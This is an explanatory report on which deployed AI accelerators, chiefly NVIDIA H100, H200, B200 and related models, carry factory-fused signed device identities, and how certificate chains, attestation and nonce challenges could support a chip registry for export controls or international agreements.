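# Which deployed AI accelerators carry signed device identities and which do not

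## What is a signed device identity, and how does it differ from a serial number?

An AI accelerator is a chip built or used mainly for AI computation, such as NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) or Huawei's Ascend chips. Some accelerators leave the factory with a signed device identity, which consists of a pair of cryptographic keys unique to one chip and a certificate in which the manufacturer confirms that the keys belong to a chip it made. Others have only a serial number, or depend on the identity of the server they are installed in.

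The difference matters for keeping a reliable list of chips, for instance to enforce export controls or check compliance with an international agreement on AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates a chip registry as feasible in the near term and compares it to nuclear material accountancy. Every advanced chip would get an identifier, and officials would track it from fabrication to destruction. They would also need to check that a chip matches its entry. A certificate registry would let them do this by having the chip sign a challenge with its certified key. How many of the chips now in data centres could pass that check depends on what each manufacturer built in and what it has published.

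### Keys, signatures and certificates

An NVIDIA H100, a data-centre GPU, holds a secret number called the private key, which should never leave the chip. A matching number, the public key, can be shared with anyone. The chip uses the private key to compute a signature on a message, and anyone with the public key can check that signature without learning the private key.

RSA, a common signature scheme, can be illustrated with small numbers. Suppose the public key is the pair (33, 3) and the private key is 7. To sign the message 4, the chip computes $4^7 \bmod 33 = 16$ (the remainder when $4^7$ is divided by 33). To check the signature, the verifier computes $16^3 \bmod 33 = 4$, which matches the message. Numbers this small are insecure because anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11 and work out the private key. Real RSA keys typically replace 33 with a number more than 600 digits long, which nobody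 has managed to factor.

Anyone can generate a key pair on a laptop and claim that it belongs to an H100, so a public key alone doesn't prove whose it is. The manufacturer therefore uses its own key to sign a certificate that contains the chip's public key and identifies the chip. A verifier also needs a reason to trust the manufacturer's key, so certificates usually come in a chain, in which the public key in each certificate verifies the signature on the next. The chain starts with a root certificate, which is typically self-signed and which the verifier must already trust. For an H100, the root certificate belongs to NVIDIA.

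### From the factory to the check

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed how an H100 proves its identity by intercepting calls inside NVIDIA's driver and verification software. Their account fits the general procedure in DMTF's *SPDM Specification*, a standard from an industry association for hardware management. Together they give this sequence:

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a secret, the Device Identity Key, into fuses on the silicon. Each chip gets a different one, and only one security processor inside the GPU can read it.
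2. NVIDIA issues a device certificate for the matching public key.
3. Perhaps years later, a verifier (a customer, an auditor, a registrar) asks for the certificate chain. Part of it comes from the GPU and the rest from NVIDIA's driver. A tampered driver could supply a false root, so the verifier substitutes its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate.
4. The verifier checks the signatures in the chain and asks an online NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates, as it might after a key leaked.
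5. The verifier sends a random number. The chip signs it, and the verifier checks the signature against the public key in the last certificate of the chain.

The random number is there to stop an impostor from replaying an old answer. DMTF's definition requires a number that outsiders cannot predict and that will almost never repeat, and suggests at least 64 random bits. That allows about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ challenges, far too many for anyone to collect the answers beforehand. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) describes how an adversary could otherwise store the chip's response, move the chip elsewhere, and send the stored response to the next challenge.

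Manufacturers' documents repeatedly mention attestation, which covers a device's state as well as its identity. The chip signs a report on its current firmware and settings, and a verifier compares the report with what it expects. On the H100, the report contains 64 records, each with a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of a component such as a piece of firmware. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, adds that an attestation improves security only if somebody grants or withholds something based on it.

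SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model) is the set of messages a host computer uses to request a device's certificates, challenge it to sign, and request its measurements (the hashes just described). It has become the common protocol for this purpose, and DMTF (2026) announced in March that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC had adopted it. The specification makes the certificate optional and leaves key generation to the manufacturer, so "supports SPDM" on a data sheet doesn't establish that a chip has a signed identity that outsiders can check.

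DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, is a recipe for deriving keys from a secret in the chip and the firmware on top of it. The factory puts a random value into the chip, Android Open Source Project's *Device Identifier Composition Engine* explains, and the chip's built-in boot code reads it at start-up. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) gives one form of the next step as

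$$\text{CDI} = \text{HMAC}(\text{UDS},\ H(\text{FMC}))$$

where UDS is the unique device secret, FMC the first code that the engine measures, $H$ a hash function and HMAC a hash that takes a secret key. The chip then blocks access to the secret before that code runs. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the result, the compound device identifier (CDI), to the secret, and any change in the first code gives a different CDI and so different keys.

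The H100 mixes its fused secret with firmware measurements to produce a separate attestation key, and its Device Identity Key signs a certificate for that key. A registrar who recorded only the attestation key could lose track of the chip at the next firmware update. The Device Identity Key stays the same whatever firmware the chip runs, so it is the one to record. A draft specification from the Open Compute Project, which develops shared data-centre standards, distinguishes revoking a certificate from deactivating it. A firmware change only deactivates the certificate for a firmware-dependent key. The certificate works again if the old firmware is restored, so an issuer who wants to disable it permanently must revoke it.

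### What a serial number lacks

A serial number is a label printed on the hardware or stored where software can read it. An inspector checks it by reading it, and anyone who has read it can repeat it. A device's signature is valid only for the random number it was asked to sign, so an eavesdropper who copies the signature can't reuse it when the inspector sends a new number.

A pending criminal case illustrates the difference. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a press release from March 2026, describes a Southeast Asian company that bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, many of which allegedly went on to China. Prosecutors allege that the defendants staged thousands of non-working replicas for auditors to find. Before a Department of Commerce inspection, one defendant and a broker allegedly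 used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers to the dummy servers and their boxes. One of the three defendants, Supermicro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, according to Fortune (2026). If the allegations are true, an inspector who compared the stickers with a list could have found every serial number in place, but a replica with no working chip would not have responded if the inspector had sent it a random number.

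A serial number read by software can also be faked, because it passes from the chip through the driver and the operating system, and whoever controls those can replace it. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes how a cloud provider that reports a GPU's model name and region to a customer could substitute a different accelerator, and often offers no attestation that would expose the switch. Trusted Computing Group similarly acknowledges that serial-number checks in the cloud reassure the customer only if the operator has accurately reported which machine should be doing the work.

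Serial numbers still work well for stocktaking by an honest operator, and the manufacturer signs any serial number included in a device certificate. But a reported serial number can't be relied on when the person reporting it has a reason to lie.

### Five identity classes

Accelerators differ in whether they have a documented key and in who can check it. Each class in this table has a test, and a chip belongs to the first class from the top whose test it meets.

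| Class | Test |
|---|---|
| 1. Publicly verifiable in ordinary use | An outsider can obtain the root certificate and revocation status, and a documented procedure gets the chip to sign a fresh challenge under its normal settings |
| 2. Publicly verifiable only in CC mode | As in class 1, except that the chip signs only in confidential-computing mode |
| 3. Verifiable only by the operator or vendor | Documents describe a signed identity in the accelerator, but outsiders lack the root certificate or any way to challenge the chip |
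| 4. Host identity only | The documented identity belongs to the server, its security chip or its virtual machine |
| 5. No documented signed identity | Public documents describe no signed identity for the accelerator or for its host |

An identity is "publicly verifiable" if the means of checking it are public. NVIDIA, for example, runs a public web service for the certificates that its attestation uses, which meets one part of the test for class 1 or 2. A stranger who wants to check a chip over the internet still needs the operator to let the challenge through.

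Confidential-computing mode (CC mode) is a GPU setting that isolates and encrypts a workload so that even the server's owner cannot read it. NVIDIA describes the H100 as producing its signed attestation report when it boots with this mode on. The H100 belongs in class 1 if it also signs with the mode off, and in class 2 if it does not. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), CC mode needs an Intel or AMD server processor with matching security features, and Gu and colleagues note that a change of mode takes effect only after the GPU resets. A registrar who depends on CC mode therefore has to ask operators to interrupt work, and cannot check a chip in a server with an incompatible processor.

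Class 3 covers chips whose keys are recognised only within one company. The Open Compute Project's draft gives two reasons a data-centre operator might issue its own certificates even for chips that arrive with the manufacturer's. One root key then covers hardware from many suppliers, and the operator has some protection if an attacker compromises a supplier's signing system. This is sensible for the operator but less useful to an outside registrar, because the registrar is examining the operator, and an operator that controls the root key can certify whatever it likes.

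With host identity (class 4), either a security chip in the server or the system that hosts a virtual machine signs. The signature can show that a particular server answered, but identifying the accelerators plugged into it still depends on what the server's software reports. Host identity therefore has the same weakness as a software-readable serial number.

Class 5 describes what is publicly documented, so a chip in this class may still have a key. Documentation is incomplete even for the H100, whose attestation feature NVIDIA advertises. Gu and colleagues found NVIDIA's security processors in published diagrams, but most of the processors' functions were not described. They had to work from patents, driver code and intercepted traffic, and still could not determine which processor performs attestation, because an NVIDIA conference talk identifies one and the company's patents identify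 another. A lack of documentation from a manufacturer that advertises no such feature is therefore weak evidence that its chips have no key. The manufacturer may have fused a secret into every chip without disclosing it. A registry can't use such a key today, but the manufacturer could perhaps move the chip up a class by publishing a root certificate and a tool, without changing the hardware. Showing that a chip has no key requires positive evidence, such as a statement from its maker.

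Documents showing that a chip supports secure boot don't establish that it has a signed device identity. In secure boot, the chip checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware before running it. The chip needs the manufacturer's public key to do this, which can be the same in every unit, but it doesn't need a secret of its own.

### What a signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that the signer could use a particular private key. The signer is normally the chip itself, though Tee and Happel warn that an attacker with physical access and laboratory equipment might extract the key.

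A valid signature does not show where a chip is. A dummy server in a warehouse could forward an inspector's challenge over the internet to a real H100 in another country and return its answer with a genuine signature. To catch this, the verifier has to time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, so a round trip of one millisecond puts the responding machine within roughly 100 km. In a network test on a rented NVIDIA B200, Alpay and Alpay got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which placed the machine within 79 km of the nearest probe. A host cannot make itself look closer than it is, but it can delay its answers to look farther away, so a slow reply proves very little.

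A chip holds no record of who legally owns it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) outlines a registry in which owners must declare their chips and the chips' locations, and each sale requires an update. A signature can confirm that a declared chip exists, but it can't reveal an undeclared one.

The signature also doesn't depend on what the chip is computing. An attestation report covers firmware and settings, and an H100 can produce the same report whether it is answering customers' questions or training a secret model. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) therefore treats the operator's account of the work as unproven and looks for independent evidence in the current the GPU draws, measured with a probe clamped to its power supply.

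## Which NVIDIA GPUs are issued a device certificate?

NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into the fuses of every H100, according to *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), a white paper by one of the company's architects. NVIDIA also describes a fused key for the H100's generation, Hopper, as a whole, and for the next generation, Blackwell. For most individual models, though, the public documents show only that the chip supports confidential computing, and the key is an inference from that. The inference is strong for the H200 and B200, fairly strong for the H800 and H20, which NVIDIA designed for sale in China, and weaker for the GH200, GB200 and GB300, which combine GPUs with NVIDIA's own central processor.

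### Why the key arrived with Hopper

NVIDIA's GPUs before Hopper had security features meant to keep bad firmware off the chip. According to Nertney, the V100 checked that its start-up firmware was authentic, the T4 also encrypted the firmware so that attackers could not easily search it for flaws, and the Ampere generation (which includes the A100) added a separate microcontroller to check whether the firmware was still valid. None of these checks needs a key unique to the GPU.

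Confidential computing does need a device certificate. When a customer rents a GPU in someone else's data centre, the customer's driver software and the GPU agree on an encryption key by exchanging messages through the owner's server. A dishonest owner could intercept these messages, pose as the GPU, agree on a key with the customer and read everything that follows. The customer therefore needs proof that a genuine NVIDIA GPU is at the other end, which a key certified by NVIDIA can provide.

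NVIDIA's engineers say that confidential computing on the company's GPUs grew out of film playback. The GPUs could already set aside a region of memory for decrypted video and stop other parts of the chip from copying it out. The engineers adapted this for Ampere GPUs and tried it with Microsoft in a private preview. It kept a customer's data secret, but it didn't hide the customer's code or prevent an attacker from altering code or data. Full confidential computing needed new hardware, which the engineers requested late in the H100's development. They don't list everything they requested, so the fused key may have been part of that request, or NVIDIA may have already planned it. Nertney and Gilson (2026), both of NVIDIA, say in the abstract of a conference talk that the company's attestation infrastructure began with confidential computing on Hopper.

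NVIDIA released early-access software for this feature in July 2023, months after customers began receiving H100s. Chips shipped before then should still have keys, because NVIDIA fuses them in the factory and Nertney's description covers every H100. But those first customers had no released software to test the keys on delivery, so the oldest units might be a sensible place to start looking for missing or faulty certificates.

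### The evidence for each model

The H100 is the only model with both an explicit statement from NVIDIA and a detailed reconstruction by outside researchers. Nertney writes in a white paper that NVIDIA keeps the public half of each identity key and destroys all copies of the private half during manufacturing. The paper covers H100s on NVIDIA's eight-GPU boards and on cards that plug into ordinary servers. Gu and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University later extracted certificates and attestation reports from H100 hardware.

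The H200, a Hopper GPU with more memory than the H100, very likely has a key fused onto it. Nertney and Mandakolathur refer to such a key in a white paper that covers Hopper and Blackwell, and NVIDIA's release notes (2025) give the same firmware requirement for running the H100 and H200 in CC mode.

NVIDIA designed the H800, and later the H20, to stay within successive US limits on exports to China. The same release notes give each model its own minimum firmware version for CC mode (96.00.5E.00.02 for the H800 and 96.00.D0.00.06 for the H20), so NVIDIA evidently prepared both for CC mode. The notes don't mention identity keys, but they specify the same verification software for all four Hopper models, and that software expects a certificate chain that includes a device identity certificate. This suggests that the H800 and H20 have such certificates, but doesn't prove it. A user can manually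 flip the setting that lets a GPU in CC mode accept work, so a GPU could run in CC mode without ever passing attestation. NVIDIA would have little reason to support the mode on a chip that could never pass, but confirming that both models can pass would take a test on an actual H20 and H800.

NVIDIA's more recent *Supported Platforms* leaves out both China-market models. It lists hardware for one software package, which runs containers (packaged applications) confidentially, so the omission is weak evidence about what is in the silicon. NVIDIA's 2026 driver notes, *Version 595.71.05(Linux)/596.36(Windows)*, list another China-market chip, the Blackwell-based RTX 6000D, among the GPUs that a virtual machine can use directly. A GPU doesn't need an identity key for that, so it is still unclear whether the RTX 6000D has one.

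Among Blackwell GPUs, the evidence for a device certificate is strongest for the B200. The 2025 release notes describe CC mode on it as generally available, and NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* gives a procedure identical to Hopper's, with the same software and form of result. The B300 and the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, a card for ordinary servers, are both on the supported-platforms list, and the release notes also cover the RTX PRO 6000.

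The GH200 joins a Hopper GPU to Grace, NVIDIA's Arm-based CPU. The GPU may well have the same kind of key as an H100, but neither the release notes nor the supported-platforms list mentions the GH200. Both documents name only Intel and AMD host processors, so NVIDIA may have left out the GH200 because of Grace. In that case, the GPU would have the key, but there would be no documented way to use it.

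Grace is also the processor in the GB200 and GB300, which carry Blackwell GPUs. The GB10, a small chip for desktop machines, doesn't support confidential computing, according to *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. A user there asked whether this applied to all Grace-Blackwell chips, including the GB200, and was told that it was specific to the GB10. That implies the GB200 does support it, but one sentence on a forum is weak evidence for a chip that data centres use in large numbers. *Secure AI*, a marketing page from the server maker Supermicro, pairs its GB300 systems with NVIDIA confidential computing. NVIDIA also offers attestation on Blackwell GPUs through Fleet Intelligence, its GPU monitoring service, but doesn't say which models qualify.

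NVIDIA's product page *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises hardware-rooted attestation for Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, and Fleet Intelligence also offers attestation on it. Nertney and Gilson discuss how to attest dozens of GPUs, processors and switches in a Vera Rubin rack as a single system. Rubin GPUs need certified keys for attestation, so they almost certainly have them, though these sources don't describe how NVIDIA installs the keys. The Vera Rubin certificates in NVIDIA's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* belong to the racks' switch trays, so they don't identify GPUs.

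| Model | Main evidence | Status of the fused key and certificate |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | Statement by Nertney; certificates extracted by Gu and colleagues | Documented by name |
| H200 | Fused key for Hopper in Nertney and Mandakolathur; CC mode in release notes from NVIDIA | Documented for the generation; strong inference for the model |
| H800, H20 | CC mode in release notes from NVIDIA | Fairly strong inference |
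| GH200 | Contains a Hopper GPU | Weak inference |
| B200 | Fused key for Blackwell in Nertney and Mandakolathur; attestation procedure from NVIDIA | Documented for the generation; strong inference for the model |
| B300 | List of supported platforms from NVIDIA | Strong inference |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition | Release notes from NVIDIA; list of supported platforms from NVIDIA | Strong inference |
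| GB200 | Contains Blackwell GPUs; reply on NVIDIA's forum | Weak to moderate inference |
| GB300 | Contains Blackwell GPUs; marketing page from Supermicro | Weak to moderate inference |
| Vera Rubin | Product page from NVIDIA; attestation in Fleet Intelligence | Attestation documented; fused key inferred |

A model's absence from a list is weak evidence in general, because NVIDIA's documentation lags behind its products. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which sets out the contents of a verification result, still describes a check that the GPU belongs to the Ampere or Hopper generation. Read literally, that would exclude every Blackwell GPU, including the B200, for which NVIDIA publishes a working procedure. (The mention of Ampere raises a separate question about the A100, which a later section takes up.)

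### The five certificates

The chain that Gu and colleagues found on the H100 has five certificates, two of them in the GPU and three in NVIDIA's driver.

| Certificate | Key that signs it | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | NVIDIA's root key (self-signed) | Driver, but the verifier substitutes its own copy |
| Model | NVIDIA's root key | Driver |
| Provisioner | Key in the model certificate | Driver |
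| Device identity | Key in the provisioner certificate | GPU |
| Attestation | Device Identity Key, fused into the chip | GPU |

Gu and colleagues state who signs the root, device identity and attestation certificates. The position of the other two certificates in the chain implies who signs them.

The first four certificates link NVIDIA to one particular chip. NVIDIA's provisioning authority signs the device identity certificate, which identifies the chip as a genuine NVIDIA GPU. The chip signs the fifth certificate, which is for an attestation key that depends on the firmware. It produces this key at start-up, after its permanent boot code has run and it has loaded and authenticated the first piece of replaceable firmware. The calculation is deterministic, so a chip that restarts with the same firmware produces the same key.

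The attestation key signs the reports, so a registrar who has recorded a chip's Device Identity Key must also check that the Device Identity Key signed the fifth certificate.

The arrangement also lets NVIDIA revoke either one chip's device identity certificate, which makes only that chip fail the check, or a provisioner certificate, which makes every chip with that certificate in its chain fail. The whole group fails because the verifier also checks whether intermediate certificates have been revoked. NVIDIA might have to revoke a provisioner certificate if an attacker stole a provisioning key and began to certify fake GPUs. A registry would then reject an unknown number of genuine chips along with the fakes, unless it had already recorded the genuine ones and was willing to keep accepting them.

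Verifiers can get a GPU's device identity certificate from NVIDIA instead of from the GPU itself. Every NVIDIA GPU contains a readable number, the Per Device Identifier, and Nertney describes an NVIDIA service that supplies the certificate for a given number. A registrar could use such a service to prepare entries for a shipment before the chips arrive. Each chip would still have to sign a challenge later, because anyone who knows its number could obtain the same certificate.

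### One verification from start to finish

Suppose a registrar wants to check an H100 in CC mode with NVIDIA driver version 550.90.07 and VBIOS version 96.00.9F.00.01, both of which are examples from NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*. (The VBIOS is the firmware that starts the chip.) Nertney breaks the procedure into 30 steps, most of which take place inside NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, an online service that examines the evidence and returns a result.

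The registrar's software generates a random number of at least 128 bits, called a nonce, and passes it through the driver to the GPU. The GPU puts its measurements and the nonce into a report and signs it with the attestation key. The software sends the report, the certificates and the nonce to NVIDIA's service over an encrypted connection.

The service first checks for reused nonces. It stores each nonce for 24 hours with a hash of the device's public key, and rejects a second request with the same pair. But each server instance keeps its own store, so a repeated request might get through if it reaches a different instance. A registrar doesn't have to rely on this check if they choose a new nonce for every request and confirm that the result contains it.

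The service next verifies the signatures along the certificate chain and checks each certificate with NVIDIA's revocation service, which uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol. The revocation service returns a signed status of "good", "revoked" or "unknown" for each certificate. An example response in NVIDIA's *API Documentation*, dated September 11, 2024, is valid for 24 hours. The example query omits the optional nonce, so an attacker could save a "good" response to such a query and reuse it for up to a day, even if NVIDIA revoked the certificate in the meantime. A verifier can require a fresh response by including its own nonce in the query, and NVIDIA's results have a field that records whether the nonce in the response matched the one in the query.

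NVIDIA can also put a certificate on hold, in which case the result includes a warning. Under the general standard for certificates, a hold is a suspension that the issuer can lift. A registrar would need a rule for chips whose certificates are on hold, since it might have to re-register any it deleted if NVIDIA lifted the hold.

The service then uses the public key from the attestation certificate to verify the signature on the report. It confirms that the report contains the nonce the registrar sent and that the firmware identifier in the attestation certificate matches the report. Together with the certificate checks, these checks show that something holding the private key of a certified H100 has just answered.

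To check the chip's state, the service then fetches two reference manifests, one for driver 550.90.07 and one for VBIOS 96.00.9F.00.01. Each is a signed list of the hashes that NVIDIA considers correct for that version. The service first checks each manifest's signature and certificates, because an attacker could otherwise supply one that matched tampered firmware. It also checks that the two manifests don't both set a value for the same position among the report's 64 records. Then it compares the chip's hashes with those in the manifests.

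Finally, the service returns a token, a short signed file with the result of each check, the hardware model and a unique device identifier. The token has an expiry time, and its signing certificate is valid for only 24 hours. The registrar verifies the token with public keys that NVIDIA publishes, then decides whether to accept the chip.

A genuine H100 can fail this procedure. NVIDIA sometimes repairs Hopper GPUs by permanently switching off a faulty memory channel, which changes the chip's measurements. An advisory from NVIDIA warns that drivers before version 550.127.05 don't recognise the change as legitimate and that attestation can therefore fail. The driver in this example is one of those affected. If the H100 had had such a repair, the main fields of its result would probably look like this:

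| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Nonce in the report matches | True |
| Certificate chain | Valid |
| Revocation status | Good |
| Signature on the report | Verified |
| Measurements match the reference values | Fail |
| Overall result | False |

A registrar who looked only at the last line would reject a real chip and might suspect its owner of tampering. The first four lines are enough for a certificate registry. The measurements matter if the registrar also wants to know that the chip is running approved firmware. If they don't match, the registrar should ask about repairs before accusing the owner.

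### What outsiders can and cannot confirm

Anyone with access to an H100 can repeat the identity checks without relying on NVIDIA's verdict. NVIDIA has published the source code of its verification tools, and Nertney describes a way to run the checks locally at sites with no internet connection, but cautions that those sites' revocation data may be out of date. Any competent programmer can also check the signatures with other software.

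Using another company's attestation service doesn't necessarily remove the reliance on NVIDIA. Intel's Trust Authority can check an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU together. It verifies the processor's evidence itself, but forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA and includes NVIDIA's answer in its own result. Without a commercial licence, users may run NVIDIA's attestation services and software only to develop a confidential-computing service, so a registry that wanted to rely on them would probably need an agreement with NVIDIA.

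The identity's trustworthiness depends in large part on closed firmware that Gu and colleagues could study only indirectly. Some of the reference values are also unclear to outsiders. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer on NVIDIA's forum correctly outlines the attestation procedure but asks what some of the values represent.

The most important claim that outsiders can't check is that NVIDIA destroys every copy of the private keys. Anyone who kept a copy could impersonate the chip by answering challenges with valid signatures. NVIDIA could also issue a certificate for a key that is not in any GPU. The company has strong commercial reasons not to keep copies or issue such certificates, since its confidential-computing customers depend on the same keys. But relying on a registry built on these certificates requires trusting NVIDIA, which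 a government may be unwilling to do if it regards the company as an arm of a rival state.

Outsiders also can't easily confirm that every shipped unit has a valid certificate. Neither Nertney nor Gu and colleagues report testing this. Nertney's sentence about each H100 describes how NVIDIA makes the chips, and actual production can differ from the design. Gu and colleagues used one server with eight H100s and assigned a single GPU to a virtual machine for testing, which is enough to show how the chain works but far too small a sample to estimate a failure rate. The revocation service can't confirm that every unit has a certificate either, because it answers queries about particular certificates and doesn't reveal how many NVIDIA has issued.

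A registrar could get a useful estimate of how many chips lack a valid certificate by testing a random sample. If a fraction $p$ of chips lacked one, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen chips would all pass is $(1-p)^n$. With $p = 0.001$ and $n = 3{,}000$, this is about 5%. So if 3,000 random chips all passed, the registrar could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in a thousand lacked a valid certificate. The sample would have to cover different models, factories and years, and even a few successful tests would be useful for the H800, H20 and Grace-based chips. The registrar should also compare the public keys in the sample, because a duplicate would reveal either a manufacturing error or one GPU responding to two tests.

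NVIDIA could probably produce a better estimate from its own records. It keeps the public key of each H100, and its online service receives a device certificate whenever a customer asks it to verify a GPU. NVIDIA could match the two sets to count how many of its chips have had their identities verified, and investigate any that failed.

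## Can a certified NVIDIA GPU prove its identity in ordinary use?

Blackwell GPUs can prove their identity in ordinary use, and NVIDIA publishes the procedure. For Hopper GPUs such as the H100, NVIDIA clearly documents a procedure only for confidential computing (CC) mode, and it is unclear from public sources whether the chip would also sign with CC mode off. On this evidence, Blackwell belongs in class 1 (publicly verifiable in ordinary use) and Hopper in class 2 (publicly verifiable only in CC mode), though a fairly simple test might move Hopper to class 1.

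Most GPUs presumably run with CC mode off, because that is the default and training or serving a model doesn't require it. If an H100 signs only with CC mode on, its fused key is of little use to a registrar when the owner has no reason to turn that mode on.

### How a Blackwell GPU signs outside CC mode

NVIDIA distributes a software library, Corelib, for collecting signed evidence from GPUs that are not in CC mode. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the library, Corelib sends SPDM requests directly to the GPU's firmware and retrieves an attestation report and the device's certificate chain. Blackwell is the only GPU generation listed as supported.

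NVIDIA's *Getting Started* lists only three requirements, which are a Blackwell GPU, administrator access to the server and a recent version of NVIDIA's attestation software. It does not mention a special processor or a virtual machine. The administrator runs one command with a nonce (256 bits in NVIDIA's example) and gets back a file containing the nonce, the signed report and the certificates.

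A registrar could therefore email a nonce to an operator and check the file that came back. The registrar must look for the nonce inside the signed report, because the file also repeats it in a separate field that anyone could change with a text editor.

NVIDIA doesn't specify which Blackwell models it tested, but Corelib runs on Arm processors as well as x86 ones. This suggests that the GB200 and GB300 have certificates, for which there is little other evidence. Their GPUs are paired with NVIDIA's Arm-based Grace processor, so they are the obvious reason to release an Arm version. This isn't conclusive, since someone could also plug an ordinary Blackwell card into an Arm server.

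A Blackwell chip's certificates probably won't expire during its lifetime either. In a sample result that Intel publishes for two Blackwell GPUs, their certificate chains expire at the end of the year 9999. The certificates for the firmware reference values expire in 2027, so NVIDIA has to keep renewing those for the firmware check to keep working.

### The daily check in Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA uses the same software in Fleet Intelligence, the GPU monitoring service it made generally available in 2026. The service tracks things like temperature, power use and errors across a customer's data centres. It monitors Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, but NVIDIA offers attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

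In *DEB Installation*, the installation notes for the agent that the service runs on each server, NVIDIA restricts attestation to "Blackwell and newer GPUs" and says that it applies to systems outside CC mode. So the check runs on servers doing ordinary work, without a change of mode. The agent also needs the Corelib package.

It goes roughly like this:

1. The customer installs the agent and enrols it with a token, which the customer creates on the page described in NVIDIA's *Settings*.
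2. Once a day, the agent asks each GPU for signed evidence. The customer can also request a check at any time.
3. NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service receives the evidence, compares it with the reference values for the GPU's firmware, and returns a pass or a fail to Fleet Intelligence.
4. The customer sees the result on a dashboard and can download it as part of a report on the fleet.

NVIDIA's *Configuration* shows that attestation is on by default. The operator can shorten the interval from 24 hours to as little as five minutes, switch attestation off with one setting, or revoke the agent's token. When NVIDIA first announced the service, it stressed that customers would opt in and install the software themselves, and denied that its GPUs contain tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. The agent is open source and can read a server's state but not change it.

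Fleet Intelligence is the best evidence that routine signature checks are practical on a large scale. Checking each of 100,000 GPUs once a day produces only a little over one report per second.

It isn't a registry, though. The pass-or-fail result covers firmware as well as identity, so a genuine chip could fail, as a repaired H100 can under older drivers. A registrar who received the downloaded report would also have to trust that the operator hadn't altered it. NVIDIA's list of settings for the agent doesn't include one for supplying a nonce, so a registrar who wanted the GPU to answer their own challenge would probably have to ask the operator to run the Corelib command separately.

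### Will a Hopper GPU sign with CC mode off?

A buyer of two second-hand H100 cards asked on NVIDIA's developer forum whether they were counterfeit, which is much the same question a registrar would have. The cards were built to plug into ordinary servers but reported a hardware ID that NVIDIA uses for the version mounted on its eight-GPU boards, and each had an unfamiliar warranty sticker over a screw. The reply in the thread, *GPU authenticity*, was to put the GPU in CC mode, use an Intel or AMD processor with matching security features, install a virtual machine and run attestation there.

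(The reply also pointed out that if somebody had removed a chip from one kind of board and soldered it onto another, attestation would still succeed. The certificate identifies the chip, whatever card it is on.)

The person who replied wrote that they could "only talk to using CC to authenticate the chip", which doesn't rule out another method. Several NVIDIA documents also suggest, but don't establish, that Hopper GPUs can prove their identity only in CC mode. Corelib's list of supported GPUs omits Hopper. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*, written for an older version of the software, advises users who can't retrieve a report or certificate to make sure that CC mode is on. The strongest evidence is probably that Fleet Intelligence doesn't include attestation for Hopper, even though one of its early customers, the cloud company Lambda, runs both Hopper and Blackwell GPUs and the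 feature would have been an obvious one to include. This suggests an obstacle, which could be in the chip, the firmware or the driver, but NVIDIA may also not have thought the engineering worthwhile for an older product.

One version of Intel's attestation software, written in C, requires CC mode for Hopper GPUs, but this adds little evidence that Hopper needs CC mode to sign. The software also requires CC mode for the B200, a Blackwell GPU, even though NVIDIA documents a way for Blackwell to sign without it. The requirement therefore reflects what Intel built the software for.

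Other NVIDIA documents suggest that a Hopper GPU might sign with CC mode off. The introduction to NVIDIA's current attestation software lists two ways to collect evidence outside CC mode from "a supported NVIDIA GPU": Corelib and NVML, the driver's ordinary management library. NVIDIA's *GPU Evidence* says the software's functions for collecting evidence work on GPUs "starting in the Hopper generation". Together, these could mean that Hopper will sign through NVML outside CC mode, but this is a guess, because the introduction doesn't name a generation and the description of the functions doesn't name a mode.

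In NVIDIA's driver source file *SPDM Object Module*, the driver opens a connection to the GPU, fetches the certificates, and then sets up an encrypted session if the GPU supports one. Fetching the certificates therefore doesn't depend on the encrypted session that confidential computing needs. But the file doesn't show what triggers this sequence, and the driver may run it only when CC mode is on.

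In the same file, the driver's function for checking certificates accepts every chain it receives. According to a comment in the code, the verifier is responsible for the real check. This matters for any registry because an H100 with an invalid certificate could run normally for years, and its owner would find out only when requesting an attestation.

On balance, it seems more likely than not that NVIDIA's current software gives no way to get a signed report from an H100 with CC mode off. Whether the chip itself is capable of it is much less clear. Someone with an H100 and administrator access could find out as follows:

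1. Install the H100 in a server whose processor supports confidential computing, and use NVIDIA's command-line tool to confirm that CC mode is off.
2. Choose a new nonce and ask for a signed report and the certificate chain through NVML. NVIDIA documents a call that takes a nonce and returns the report, and NVIDIA documents a second call that returns the certificate. Both have "conf compute" in their names, and neither description covers what happens with the mode off.
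3. If the GPU returns both, check the chain against NVIDIA's root certificate, then check the report's signature and nonce.
4. Turn CC mode on and repeat the request on the same GPU. This confirms that the equipment works, and if both attempts succeeded, the device identity certificates should match.

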